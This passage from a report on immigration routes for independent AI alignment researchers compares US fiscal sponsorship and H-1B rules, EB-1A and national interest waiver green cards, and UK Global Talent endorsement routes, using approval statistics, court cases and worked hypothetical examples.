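The sponsor needs someone who can manage the researcher. For a theorist, that might mean agreeing on a research plan, reading drafts, reviewing performance and being able to dismiss them. The manager doesn't need to choose which theorem to prove next. But if the researcher controls everything and the sponsor only runs the payroll, an immigration officer might reasonably doubt that the sponsor is an employer.

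Under the regulation NAFSA reproduces, if a researcher moves from Berkeley to Boston, the sponsor has to get a new labor condition application certified and file an amended petition before the researcher starts work there. Moving to another office in the same area doesn't normally require this if the job stays the same. Short assignments elsewhere, generally up to 30 days a year, don't either. A second organisation that wants to pay the researcher for part-time work normally has to file its own petition.

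The sponsor also takes a legal risk for a modest fee. TSNE, a fiscal sponsor in the United States, says that a Model A sponsor is liable for what project employees do in the course of their work and for the project's other debts. An H-1B adds the duty to pay the required wage. In the $120,000 example, the sponsor's fee was $6,000 to $12,000. At a salary of about $90,000, one to two months of unfunded wages would use up that fee.

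A sponsor could protect itself by requiring the whole grant in advance and keeping a reserve. It could also place the project in a limited liability company that it owns, which *The Models* lists as Model L. This would protect the sponsor from some of the project's liabilities, but a lawyer would have to work out whether the sponsor or the company should employ the researcher, and whether the company would share the sponsor's cap exemption.

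### When the grant ends before the visa

USCIS can approve an H-1B for up to three years, but not beyond the period covered by the labor condition application. Since an H-1B employer can't suspend the salary between grants, a sponsor with one year of funding will usually do best to request one year. If it requests longer and the grant runs out, it has to find more money or end the job. If it ends the job, it must notify USCIS to end its duty to pay wages.

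Annual renewals also carry a risk, because the proposal to end deference to earlier approvals covers the H-1B as well as the O-1. According to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes To End Deference To Prior Approvals* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security argues that deference allows mistaken or fraudulent approvals to continue. It expects the change to cause about 6,000 more requests for evidence a year, and petitions that receive one take a median of 64 more days.

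For a theorist on one-year grants, an officer could reconsider every year whether the job is genuine and requires a degree. The researcher can generally keep working for up to 240 days while a timely extension with the same employer is pending. The sponsor still has to show that it has a job to offer, so the next grant needs to arrive before the old status ends.

If it doesn't, the researcher may have up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave. This grace period covers H-1B, O-1 and TN workers, among others, according to *United States* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen. It ends sooner if the person's authorised stay does, so it gives no extra time to someone whose job and status expire on the same day. Officers can also shorten or refuse it. They rarely did so in the past, but Fragomen reports that refusals have recently become more common.

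An H-1B worker can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer files a petition, so the 60-day grace period might be enough to move to another fiscal sponsor that has already agreed to help. It is not much time to win a new grant and then arrange a sponsor and a certified wage application. The LTFF's median response time alone used to be 29 days.

In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the grace period. If the rule becomes final, people whose jobs end early would have to leave the country immediately unless they had another right to stay, and some could face deportation proceedings. A fiscal sponsor could reduce this risk by warning the researcher months before the money runs out and continuing to employ them while they look for a new post. To keep employing them, it would need enough money in reserve to cover their salary.

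### One visa office for the whole field

In an online discussion about visas for AI safety workers, one participant listed well-known organisations in the field that could probably offer visas to their own employees. Another asked whether a single organisation could become "the visa people" and do most of the immigration work for all of them, but wondered whether the work took too little time to justify this or was too difficult to outsource.

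A reply suggested that fiscal sponsors such as Rethink Priorities and Effective Ventures could handle visas for the small AI safety organisations they sponsored. It also suggested there was room for more sponsors, since another charity, Rethink Charity, was closing its fiscal sponsorship programme.

The proposal could mean two different things. One is a shared office that prepares documents, tracks deadlines and hires lawyers, while each organisation remains the employer and signs its own petitions. This is legally simple and would help small non-profits that have never petitioned before, but it would not help a researcher who has no employer.

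The other version would hire the researchers itself, as a Model A sponsor that specialises in visas, which is much closer to what Thibodeau was looking for. The office would need to supervise their research, guarantee their wages and, ideally, qualify as cap-exempt. If it employed people but sent them to work in other organisations, the rules on third-party placements would apply. The Department of Homeland Security already looks mainly at the host's requirements when deciding whether such a job needs a specialised degree, and the rule now under review would add more oversight.

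Some evidence suggests that the work can justify a specialist. In 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy advertised for a *Business Immigration Associate* to join a three-person team handling immigration and global employment for its own staff. It asked for at least three years of relevant experience and offered baseline compensation of about $117,000. The work was clearly more than occasional paperwork, although visas were only part of it because the team also managed staff who lived abroad.

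A sponsor that charged 5–10% would need $1.2–2.3 million in annual project revenue just to pay one such person. A shared office could therefore make sense for twenty researchers on $100,000 grants, but hardly for three. It would probably need a grant of its own to get started.

### Could a UK charity do the same?

A British charity could in principle hire a grantee and sponsor a Skilled Worker visa. It would need a Home Office licence, a genuine vacancy and a salary that meets the visa threshold, but there is no lottery. The general minimum salary is £41,700, so if the charity took 10% of the grant as a fee, the grant would have to be at least £46,300 a year, plus employer taxes, pension contributions and visa costs. Many theory grants are large enough, although the going rate for the occupation may be higher than the general minimum.

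AI Safety Support (AISS), the non-profit that used to pay MATS stipends, once considered sponsoring UK visas. In a farewell comment to somebody leaving AISS, Thibodeau, posting as jacquesthibs, wrote that they had talked about setting up sponsorship within one or two years. He called the end of that work "a bit unfortunate" for him, because the lack of a sponsor might affect whether he moved to Britain, and hoped somebody else might take it up. No UK charity appears to have publicly offered visa sponsorship to independent alignment researchers since.

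A current job at GovAI, a research organisation, suggests one reason. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* programme pays people a salary for one year while they start an AI governance or safety project, and helps them arrange a fiscal sponsor for a new non-profit. London participants typically receive between £70,000 and £113,500, far above the general visa threshold. But GovAI can't sponsor their visas, because the role "involves building your own organization". It offers to help them explore visas that don't need a sponsor.

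GovAI's reason only partly applies to a theorist who wants to do research and doesn't plan to found anything. A charity could employ that person in its own research programme, assign them a manager and control the job description. The Home Office might still question whether the vacancy was genuine if the charity had created it for one person who brought their own funding. The charity would have the best case if it wanted the research done anyway and would consider hiring someone else if the grantee left.

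An established research organisation would also risk its sponsor licence, so it has good reason to refuse an unusual case. A new charity created for this purpose would have less to lose, but it would have to persuade the Home Office that it could supervise its researchers and pay them for as long as it had promised.

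## Can a researcher apply for a US green card without an employer?

A researcher can petition for a green card without an employer in two categories. The EB-1A is for people of extraordinary ability, and the EB-2 national interest waiver is for people whose work matters enough to the country that USCIS waives the usual job offer. A theorist who lives on a grant can file for either from anywhere in the world. But USCIS now refuses about two thirds of EB-1A petitions and nearly half of waiver petitions, and a researcher whose petition is approved may still wait years for the green card.

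### How the EB-1A compares with the O-1A

The EB-1A test is very similar to the O-1A test. USCIS's *Extraordinary Ability*, the policy manual's chapter on the EB-1A, requires a major international award or at least three of ten criteria, followed by a final merits determination. The O-1A has eight criteria, but the EB-1A's two extra ones cover artistic exhibitions and commercial success in the performing arts, so they don't help a theorist. Mira, the invented theorist with two workshop papers, would probably fail the EB-1A test for the same reasons as before.

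To apply for an EB-1A, Mira wouldn't have to find a petitioner, sign a contract or get an opinion from a peer group. She would have to show that she intends to continue working in her field and that her work will substantially benefit the United States. USCIS interprets that benefit broadly, and her grant application already contains a research plan.

The acclaim must also be "sustained". USCIS sets no minimum age or number of years, but officers check whether someone known for a past achievement has kept up comparable acclaim. A theorist whose one influential essay appeared in 2021 would need evidence of more recent recognition.

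An earlier O-1 approval can count as background in an EB-1A petition but doesn't decide it, according to Infobae's *La “visa Einstein” de Estados Unidos ya rechaza más solicitudes* (2026). USCIS approves a far larger share of O-1 petitions than EB-1A petitions, so an O-1 holder may still be denied a green card.

### Mukherji v. Miller

Anahita Mukherji, an Indian journalist, met five of the ten EB-1A criteria, but USCIS denied her petition. At the final merits determination, the officer found that she had not shown sustained acclaim after 2015. She sued in September 2024. On January 28, 2026, Judge Joseph Bataillon in Nebraska ordered USCIS to approve the petition, as Espinoza Jaen (2026) reported in *Nebraska Federal Court Challenges USCIS’s “Final Merits” Requirement in EB‑1A Case*.

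The judge objected because USCIS had created the second step without inviting public comment or giving a clear reason for it. Klasko's *A Changing Landscape for Extraordinary Ability* (2026) traces the step to a December 2010 policy memo, which USCIS based on *Kazarian*, an appeals court decision. The judge also relied on *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court decision that requires courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

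USCIS appealed, then withdrew the appeal on June 10, 2026. Mukherji won her case, but the ruling changed almost nothing for anyone else because a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts. An appeals court ruling against USCIS could have had a much wider effect. *USCIS Withdraws Appeal in Mukherji* (Mehta and Chowdhary, 2026) suggests that the agency may have withdrawn to avoid that risk. USCIS has not rescinded its policy, and officers still refuse people who meet three or more criteria.

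Lawyers can now cite the decision when they answer a request for evidence or challenge a vague refusal in court. A lawsuit would probably take too long for a theorist on a grant. Mukherji waited 16 months for a ruling, then more than four months for the government to drop its appeal.

### The national interest waiver

An EB-2 green card normally requires an employer to offer a job and obtain a labor certification, in which the Department of Labor confirms that hiring the foreign worker won't displace qualified Americans. Certification can take a year or more. USCIS can waive both requirements in the "national interest", a term Congress did not define.

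The researcher must first qualify for EB-2, either as a professional with an advanced degree or as a person of exceptional ability, meaning expertise significantly above what is usual in the field. A bachelor's degree plus five years of experience can substitute for the advanced degree. Immigration lawyer Loke Walsh warns in *Self-Petitioning Green Card Applications* that the degree alone is no longer enough, because the occupation must also require at least a bachelor's. Someone without a degree would have to prove exceptional ability.

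USCIS then applies a test from *Matter of Dhanasar*, a 2016 decision by its appeals office. The petitioner must meet all three parts:

1. The proposed endeavor has both substantial merit and national importance.
2. The person is well positioned to advance it.
3. On balance, it would benefit the United States to waive the job offer and labor certification.

Suppose Mira has a master's degree in mathematics. She proposes to work out the conditions under which an AI agent will let its operators switch it off, and to turn those conditions into tests that developers can use.

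Substantial merit should be easy to show, since the category covers science and technology. National importance is harder. The work doesn't have to be national in scope, so someone working alone can qualify, but "AI safety matters to America" is a claim about the whole field rather than Mira's project. National Law Review's *What Recent USCIS Data Means for EB-2 NIW, EB-1A Petitioners* (2026) advises petitioners to define the endeavor narrowly and tie it to a specific benefit. It also reports that officers now prefer measurable impact to future potential.

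That preference is awkward for alignment theory, much of which is meant to be useful for systems more capable than today's. Mira's best evidence would be that somebody has already used her work, such as a developer who built an evaluation on one of her definitions or a government institute that cited her theorem in its guidance. Independent letters would help if they explained exactly which parts of her work the writers had used. Core science and fields close to national security still do well, so she could also explain how loss of control over an AI system would affect security, as long as her own research addresses that problem.

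To show that she is well positioned, Mira can submit her education, her record, a plan and any progress so far. Officers also consider interest from potential customers, users or investors. Her $80,000 grant helps more here than in an O-1 petition because it shows that someone outside the project reviewed the plan and funded it. Still, one year of funding is weak evidence for a research programme that might take five. Loke Walsh also notes a newer demand for a direct link between the person's qualifications and the endeavor. A mathematics degree fits Mira's proposal well, but a self-taught theorist with a history degree would have more to explain.

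The balancing part suits independent researchers fairly well. Mira has no employer to apply for a labor certification, and the project comes from her own ideas, so it isn't a vacancy that an American could fill. An officer could object that she can publish the same theorems from Montreal, so she should explain what being in the United States would add, such as regular work with the developers who would use her tests.

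Loke Walsh calls the waiver "much easier than EB-1A". It seems the better choice for most theorists, because they don't have to prove that they are at the very top of their field. Mira would have a reasonable case if she had evidence that a laboratory had used her results, but probably not if she had only forum posts and a plan.

### Why approval rates fell

Espinoza Jaen gives the approval rates for seven quarters, from October 2024 to June 2026.

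| Fiscal quarter | EB-1A | National interest waiver | O-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 74.7% | 62.7% | 94.4% |
| 2025, second | 72.7% | 67.3% | 94.6% |
| 2025, third | 66.5% | 54.0% | 93.8% |
| 2025, fourth | 53.4% | 35.7% | 92.7% |
| 2026, first | 47.5% | 42.5% | 91.0% |
| 2026, second | 41.8% | 48.1% | 91.2% |
| 2026, third | 32.2% | 55.3% | 91.0% |

The EB-1A rate may have fallen further since. Lawfully, an immigration analytics firm, estimated about 27% for July to September 2026.

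The National Foundation for American Policy's *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for High-Skilled Immigrants and Temporary Visas* (2026) blames the Trump administration for the rise in denials. Officials had issued no new regulations for either category, and the foundation argues that such a large change indicates pressure from the agency's political leadership. Some individual refusals fit that explanation. A Memphis lawyer described a technology entrepreneur who could not get an EB-1A despite having raised more than $60 million, sold businesses and appeared in 20 news stories. However, the Washington Post could not establish that anyone had ordered officers to be tougher, according to IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* (2026).

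Approvals may also have fallen because petitions got worse. UA.News' *US visa approvals for exceptional professionals fall to 32%* (2026) reports that Finn Reynolds of Lawfully thinks stricter scrutiny may have combined with a rise in poorly prepared petitions, including ones that people wrote with AI or copied from templates. This is plausible because self-petitioners don't have to convince an employer first.

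The foundation's figures give some support to both. Adding each year's decisions to the growth in pending cases implies roughly 19,900 new EB-1A petitions in fiscal year 2024 and 29,200 in 2025, a surge of nearly half. But new petitions held steady at about 7,300 a quarter throughout 2025, while the approval rate dropped by 21 percentage points. Some of the later decisions were on older petitions, so the comparison is inexact, but volume alone doesn't explain the drop.

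Waiver petitions surged earlier, rising from 14,610 in fiscal year 2021 to 39,810 in 2023, after the Biden administration issued more generous guidance. The approval rate fell from about 96% in 2022 to 71% in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The foundation reports that immigration lawyers had expected some decline because the guidance probably attracted more marginal cases.

Between the last quarter of fiscal year 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the waiver approval rate rose by about 20 points while the EB-1A rate fell by 21. Neither a general crackdown on self-petitioners nor a flood of AI-written petitions easily explains this, since either should have lowered both rates. USCIS doesn't publish its reasons for individual decisions, so nobody outside the agency can separate the causes. Stricter officers probably account for more of the EB-1A's fall than weaker petitions do, because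 the rate more than halved in 18 months without any comparable rise in filings after the first quarter of 2025.

### The queue after approval

Approval of the petition only establishes that the person qualifies. He or she still needs a green card number, and Congress provides about 140,000 employment-based numbers a year, which also cover spouses and children. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the combined family and employment total, so a Canadian citizen born in Delhi generally waits in the Indian queue.

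The date USCIS receives the petition usually becomes the person's "priority date", which sets their place in the queue. Each month the State Department publishes cut-off dates, and people with earlier priority dates can get their green cards. National Law Review's *November 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) lists the dates below, which did not change in December, according to Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026).

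| Country of birth | EB-1 | EB-2, including the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries | No queue | April 1, 2025 |
| Mainland China | August 1, 2023 | October 1, 2021 |
| India | February 1, 2023 | November 1, 2013 |

A theorist born in Canada who files a waiver petition in December 2026 is therefore about 20 months behind the cut-off date. The wait could be longer than that, because the date moved forward by only five and a half months between March and December. At that pace, the cut-off would take nearly three years to reach December 2026. Loke Walsh gives a range of 2 to 3.5 years.

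For people born in India, the EB-2 queue is too long to offer a realistic way to move soon. The EB-1 queue is much faster, but its Indian cut-off has moved back a month since March. Hindustan Times' *US visa bulletin December 2026* (2026) reports that the State Department has warned that other dates may also move back if demand requires it.

The petition itself is quick compared with the queue. The median processing time for all employment-based green-card petitions was 3.9 months in April to June 2026, according to Financial Express' *35,767 Green Card applicants’ work permits denied* (2026). Premium processing costs $2,965, the same as for an O-1. It is also as fast for an EB-1A as for an O-1, but USCIS can take up to 45 business days for a waiver. A self-petitioner also pays a $1,015 filing fee, and later applying for the green card from inside the country costs $2,330 with work and travel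 permits. The total with premium processing is $6,310, excluding legal fees.

### The May 2026 memo on adjustment of status

People already in the United States can usually complete the process there through adjustment of status. Everyone else applies for an immigrant visa at a consulate. On May 22, 2026, USCIS announced that temporary visitors who wanted a green card would have to go home to apply, "except in extraordinary circumstances".

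News India Times' *U.S. Citizenship And Immigration Services Will Grant ‘Adjustment Of Status’* (2026) quotes the agency's reasons. The agency said temporary visits should not become the first step towards a green card. It also said that if people apply from home, the government doesn't have to find and remove those who stay illegally after a refusal, and that sending cases to consulates would free USCIS staff for other work.

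The memo behind the announcement was narrower and did not forbid applications from inside the country, as JURIST's *US immigration memo directs most green card applicants to apply from abroad* (2026) explains. USCIS told officers to treat adjustment (applying from inside the country) as an exceptional favour and consular processing (applying from abroad) as the ordinary route, with more leeway for people on visas such as the H-1B that allow them to plan a permanent stay. Even an H-1B worker has no guarantee of approval, because officers still weigh the whole case.

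After businesses and lawyers objected, officials softened the message. One said the policy would have "no noticeable impact on highly qualified applicants and skilled professionals" who had followed the law, according to Forum Together's *USCIS Memorandum on Adjustment of Status Within the United States* (2026). Early figures are consistent with that claim. USCIS denied about 7% of employment-based adjustment applications in April to June 2026, roughly the same share as before, but the memo was in force for only the last six weeks of that period.

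Applying for a green card is riskier on a J-1 or B-1 visa than on an H-1B. J-1 and B-1 visitors promised to leave, and officers must treat conduct inconsistent with the purpose of admission as highly relevant. A theorist who came for a three-month visit and applied in the second month would give an officer an obvious ground for refusal.

On October 5, 2026, unions, immigrant groups and six applicants filed *American Association of University Professors v. Mullin* in Massachusetts. They argue that USCIS unlawfully counts applying from inside the United States against applicants, then demands "unusual or even outstanding" circumstances to outweigh it. They also challenge the August policy alert on denials without a request for evidence. USCIS called the suit frivolous, according to Hindustan Times' *US green card rules lawsuit* (2026). Both policies remained in force when the plaintiffs filed.

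The government has a fairly strong argument because Congress wrote that officials "may" adjust a person's status at their discretion. The plaintiffs' better argument is probably that, if the memo created a new rule, USCIS should have invited public comment first. USCIS also failed to invite comment in Mukherji's case.

### Why this rarely helps on a one-year grant

Suppose Mira was born in Canada, lives in Montreal and receives a one-year grant in January 2027. If she filed for an EB-1A with premium processing and won, she could have an approved petition by February. A consulate would then have to issue her immigrant visa, which can take up to two years, so her grant could end before she received it. With a national interest waiver, she would spend perhaps three years in the queue before the consular stage.

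A pending or approved petition doesn't let her live or work in the United States while she waits for a green card. It may also make a short visit harder to arrange, as it can for a J-1 visitor. To use this grant in Berkeley, she would also need a temporary visa.

The route works better for people who already have an O-1 or H-1B, which they can keep while they apply. If an H-1B worker has an approved petition but is still in the queue, their employer can extend the H-1B beyond the normal six years. Once applicants can apply for adjustment of status, they can also request a work permit, which would let them leave their employer and live on grants before the green card arrives. They may not get the permit quickly, because USCIS denied 44% of those requests in April to June 2026.

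A theorist who expects to want to live in the United States several years from now might also file a waiver petition now to get a place in the queue. National Law Review advises people who may qualify for both categories to file both, since they can use whichever has the shorter queue. Filing both doubles the petition fees, so it makes sense mainly for someone with a strong record and money to spare.

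### High Impact Aliens

Researchers who don't know which of these routes could fit them can get informal help through the EA Forum. In *Announcing High Impact Aliens*, Chan offered free 30-minute calls about US work visas to people in effective altruism and AI safety, and a Signal group chat for those going through the process. The project is aimed especially at people who can't afford a consultation with a lawyer. Chan is not a lawyer and recommends hiring one if possible.

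One reader objected that people who can't pay a lawyer are unlikely to have the achievements needed to self-petition, particularly under the current administration. High pay is one of the criteria for extraordinary ability. The reader added that people with an employer should be getting help from the employer's lawyer, so they expected the service to attract mostly weak cases and advised it to avoid extraordinary-ability visas.

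Chan accepted much of this and admitted that the announcement had emphasised the exciting options too heavily. Chan wrote that most people who ask about an O-1 shouldn't file for one, but that telling them so in half an hour is useful if it saves them months and thousands of dollars. Some people need years to build up their evidence, so they benefit from starting early. Chan had spoken to two people by then, and both called the conversation tremendously helpful.

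The objection is stronger for the EB-1A than for the waiver, which doesn't require high pay or a place at the top of the field. A theorist living on $5,000 a month could still have produced influential work. But the reader is probably right about most people who would call, and a volunteer who encouraged a weak petition could cost someone a large part of their grant. Some immigration lawyers, including Loke Walsh, assess CVs for free, so a caller with a plausible case can get a professional opinion before paying.

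## Which UK visas are open to a researcher without an employer?

Several visas let a researcher on a personal grant move to Britain without an employer. The Global Talent visa is the most useful because it allows self-employment and can lead to permanent residence, but most applicants first need a British academic or technology body to endorse them. The youth, graduate and visitor routes need no endorsement, but they are shorter, and eligibility mostly depends on nationality, age or university.

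### How the Global Talent visa works

The researcher first applies for endorsement to the Home Office, which passes the application to an organisation with expertise in the field. Once endorsed, the researcher has three months to apply for the visa itself. The Home Office then checks the researcher's identity, immigration history and any general grounds for refusal. Winners of certain prestigious prizes can skip endorsement.

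According to the government's guidance, *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*, Global Talent visa holders can take a job, work for themselves or run a company. They can also leave a job without telling the Home Office. A gap between grants therefore doesn't threaten their permission to stay, as it could on an H-1B, although they can't claim most state benefits in the meantime. The visa has no minimum salary and no language test. Applicants choose its length, up to five years, and can renew it as often as they like if they still qualify.

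The process is quick enough for a researcher with a one-year grant. Endorsement usually takes two weeks on a fast-track route and five weeks by peer review, and the visa decision takes another three weeks for people outside the UK or eight for people inside it. Researchers can apply for both at once, but the Home Office may reject the visa application if the endorsement fails.

For people already in Britain, a pending visa application extends their stay until the decision, but a pending endorsement application doesn't. Under the *Immigration Rules Appendix Global Talent*, visitors can't switch to this visa from inside the country, so a visiting researcher who decides to stay must leave and apply from abroad.

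Researchers have four routes to endorsement:

| Route | What the researcher needs | Can an independent theorist use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | An academic or research job at an approved UK institution | Only by taking the job |
| Fellowship | A listed fellowship, held now or within the last five years | Only with a suitable academic award |
| Endorsed funder | A large enough grant from a listed funder, and a listed host | Rarely |
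| Peer review | A doctorate or equivalent experience, and strong letters | Possibly |

### Appointments and fellowships

The appointment route is for people who have accepted a job at an approved university or research institute. Until April 2026, the job had to involve leading or directing research. The British Academy's *Global Talent Visa* says it can now also be one in which research is a primary function. The University of Bristol's *Upcoming and recent changes to the immigration system* dates this change to April 8. The Royal Academy of Engineering says the job must still require a PhD or equivalent research experience.

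This doesn't help a theorist whom no university wants to hire. But someone who takes such a job has much more freedom than on a Skilled Worker visa, because they can later resign and live on a grant without applying again. Accepting a post with no intention of doing it would be a bad idea, since the endorsing body can withdraw the endorsement the researcher needs to extend the visa or settle.

The fellowship route does not require a job offer. The researcher must hold a peer-reviewed fellowship or award on a list kept by Britain's national academies, or have held one in the last five years. UKRI, the government's main research funding agency, offers several of these. A programme such as MATS is unlikely to qualify just because it calls its participants fellows. The route is better suited to a former academic who won a recognised fellowship three years ago and now works independently.

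### Testing alignment grants against the endorsed-funder rules

UKRI manages the endorsed-funder route. More than 12,500 people from over 130 countries had used it by August 2026, according to Innovate UK's *Global Talent visa expanded to innovative research businesses*. It looks promising for somebody with a grant and no employer, because the researcher needs only a host. The conditions are strict, though:

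- The grant must be worth at least £30,000 and last at least two years.
- It must come from a funder on UKRI's list, normally through open competition.
- A UK organisation on a second list must employ or host the researcher, with at least a year left on the contract or hosting agreement.
- The researcher must be essential to the project and spend at least half of their working time on it.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global talent* confirms the minimum value, length and share of working time. Researchers who direct a project also need a PhD or equivalent research experience. Specialists who contribute technical skills to someone else's project can qualify with a bachelor's degree or comparable experience.

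Most of the alignment grants described earlier don't qualify, whether or not the researcher has a host. The table assumes an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Grant | At least £30,000? | At least two years? | Listed funder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF average, $37,000 | No, about £28,000 | Usually not | No |
| Wentworth, $180,000 | Yes | No, one year | No |
| MacDermott, $24,000 | No, about £18,000 | No, three months | No |
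| Kosoy, $100,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

Newer funders may give enough money. Individuals can apply for Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which typically ranges from $10,000 to over $300,000. A grant at the top of that range would easily pass the £30,000 test, but it would also have to last two years, and Foresight would have to be on the list.

As of May 2025, *UK Research and Innovation endorsed funders* included the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the US National Science Foundation, but not the LTFF, SFF, Manifund or Open Philanthropy. *UKRI endorsement* (2020), which records changes to the list, shows that UKRI had added eleven more funders by March 2026. They range from the Novo Nordisk Foundation to Bowel Cancer UK, and none specialises in alignment.

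The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs ambitious research, is one of the listed funders and has funded mathematical AI safety projects through its Safeguarded AI programme. A theorist named on a two-year ARIA grant would have a much better chance on this route than someone with a larger private grant.

The host list also omits the organisations where many alignment researchers would want to work. As of May 2026, the *UKRI list of approved research organisations* included every UK university, the Alan Turing Institute, ARIA and the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, but no organisation devoted to alignment. A theorist could reasonably approach a mathematics department or the London Institute, but would have to persuade it to sign a hosting agreement and vouch for their role in the project.

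On August 6, 2026, the government added more than 100 businesses to the host list. Its examples included AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover, but no AI safety organisation. Capital Law's *Global Talent Visa Update* points out that joining one of these businesses doesn't automatically qualify a researcher, because the work still needs an eligible grant.

The lists of endorsed funders and hosts can change. UKRI's *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK* invites nominations for both, and the Royal Society's *Route 3* explains how British and foreign funders can ask about joining. UKRI expects an endorsed funder to be prestigious and to have an excellent record of funding researchers after rigorous peer review. Manifund would struggle to meet that standard, because a single regrantor can decide to fund a project. Foresight sends strong proposals to technical advisers, which is closer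 to peer review.

Even if an alignment funder were endorsed, it would have to offer two-year grants to help many theorists. Nominating a host could be more useful in the short term, because government funders are already endorsed. A small alignment organisation approved by UKRI could host people on eligible grants without a Skilled Worker licence.

### Does an Alignment Project award help?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It offers £50,000 to £1 million per project and has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average award is roughly £450,000, far more than a typical personal grant.

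AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and UKRI endorses every UK ministerial department as a funder, so an award that AISI pays for directly should qualify. Awards paid for directly by UKRI, ARIA or the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which also back the project, should qualify too. But the coalition also includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, which are not on the list of endorsed funders, so a researcher would need to check who is funding the award.

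Length is the bigger problem, because the endorsed-funder route requires an award of at least two years. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the wider programme. A six-month award would fail even if it were worth £1 million, while £50,000 over two years could pass. Only projects at the very top of the 6-to-24-month range have a good chance.

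AISI's rules for independent researchers are also confusing. AISI says that a lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the grant, which normally excludes PhD students. But it also says that independent researchers are welcome and will usually be paired with a "sponsoring organisation" to receive and manage the money. AISI decides these matches case by case.

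The sponsoring organisation is much like a fiscal sponsor, so it may have neither a licence to sponsor visas nor a place on UKRI's host list. AISI allows researchers to be based in any country, so the award wouldn't require them to move.

Small hosts might find the payment terms difficult. *How to apply* says AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after progress reports, and makes one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. Without an advance, somebody else would have to cover the first month's salary. AISI doesn't list visa fees as an eligible cost, so a researcher should ask about them before including them in the budget.

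An Alignment Project award would probably help most as evidence for peer review. An independent panel assesses the final applications, and the academies consider research funding when judging a person's record. A six-month award could support a peer-review application even though it is too short for the endorsed-funder route.

Applications are currently closed. AISI's *Our priority research areas* said they should reopen in summer 2026. AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

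### Peer review

Peer review is the main option for a theorist without an academic job or an endorsed grant. According to the government guidance *Peer review*, the Royal Society assesses applicants in science and medicine, the Royal Academy of Engineering those in engineering and technology, and the British Academy those in the humanities and social science. A theorist who proves theorems might apply to the Royal Society, and one who writes about the philosophy of agency to the British Academy. Both must work in a discipline on the approved list.

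The two standards are exceptional talent, for people who already lead their field, and exceptional promise, for people early in their careers who could become leaders. Most theorists who have spent a few years on personal grants would choose promise, and at these three academies it leads to settlement just as quickly as talent.

#### Who counts as an active researcher

Applicants must be active researchers, but it isn't clear whether an unaffiliated person qualifies. One part of the immigration rules requires work in "an academic, industry or government research institution". Under the specific rules for peer review, an active researcher is only "typically" in a university, research institute or industry, and these are examples in the guidance.

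An independent theorist fits the looser wording but may not fit the stricter wording. An affiliation would reduce this risk. A visiting post at a university would be good evidence, and a job at a fiscal sponsor with its own research programme, such as Convergence Analysis, might be too. A theorist could also argue that a research company they own is part of industry, but the academy might not accept this if the company has one employee and no products.

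The researcher also needs a PhD or equivalent research experience. The University of Cambridge interprets "equivalent" as two or three years. It tells its staff that experience gained during study doesn't count, so a master's dissertation or an unfinished PhD wouldn't contribute. Somebody like Wentworth, who never went to graduate school, could get those years through full-time research.

#### The letters

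Every applicant needs a recommendation from an "eminent person" who lives in the UK, knows them and their work, and has internationally recognised expertise in the field. The letter must explain:

- how the author knows the applicant
- what the applicant has achieved and why it shows talent or promise
- what the applicant plans to do, and how both they and the UK would benefit

An American professor can't write the main letter, however famous they are or however well they know the research, which is awkward for an applicant whose contacts are all in Berkeley. A theorist who might want to move should therefore get to know British researchers long before applying, perhaps by working with one remotely. Someone who has only met the applicant at a conference probably can't write a detailed enough letter.

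Applicants for exceptional talent need a second letter from a senior member of a reputable UK research organisation. The writer needn't know the applicant, but must give an objective opinion of the applicant's reputation. The Royal Society's *Route 4* suggests a professor, head of department or chief executive, and gives more weight to letters from senior people.

#### What reviewers look for

An academy first checks that the applicant is eligible, then sends the application to experts in the field. The experts consider the applicant's originality, independence, publications, prizes and funding, the quality of their research vision, and whether they have a credible plan for work in Britain. In exceptional promise applications, the experts judge the applicant's contribution relative to their career stage.

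This route could suit alignment theorists better than the O-1 because a mathematician who reviews the application can follow a proof and judge whether it is original, while an immigration officer usually can't. The reviewer may still know nothing about alignment or think little of work outside journals. Applicants must give full references for their most significant publications, including the publisher, which is easier for a conference paper than a LessWrong post.

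Mira, the hypothetical theorist with two workshop papers and an $80,000 grant, would probably find the exceptional promise standard easier to meet than the O-1's, which requires her to be at the very top of her field. She could present the grant as research funding and her forum posts as part of a coherent research programme. She would still need two or three years of research outside her studies, a persuasive answer on affiliation and an eminent supporter in Britain. With only one year of independent work, she would do better to wait before applying.

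An independent researcher's chances of getting this visa are hard to estimate. The Royal Society says the endorsing bodies can't advise on the likelihood of success, and no approval rate for independent researchers seems to be public. No alignment researcher appears to have published a detailed account of getting the visa while living on a personal grant.

A researcher has less to lose by applying in the UK than in the United States. One who waits for an endorsement before applying for the visa risks only the £561 endorsement fee and the time the application takes. If the academy refuses, they can ask for a review, but the review doesn't extend a stay that is about to expire.

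### The digital technology route

Some alignment researchers could apply to Tech Nation, which endorses people in digital technology. Mondaq's *AI Immigration Routes* describes this as an uncapped option for programmers, machine learning engineers and business leaders.

A technical applicant must show proven expertise in building or using a technology stack and in building technical infrastructure. Thibodeau's work on software for alignment researchers fits that description well, but a theorist's pen-and-paper work doesn't, even if it is about AI.

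Applicants must then provide at least two pieces of evidence for two of four criteria:

- innovation as a founder, or as an employee working on a new digital field or concept
- recognition for work outside their occupation that advances the field
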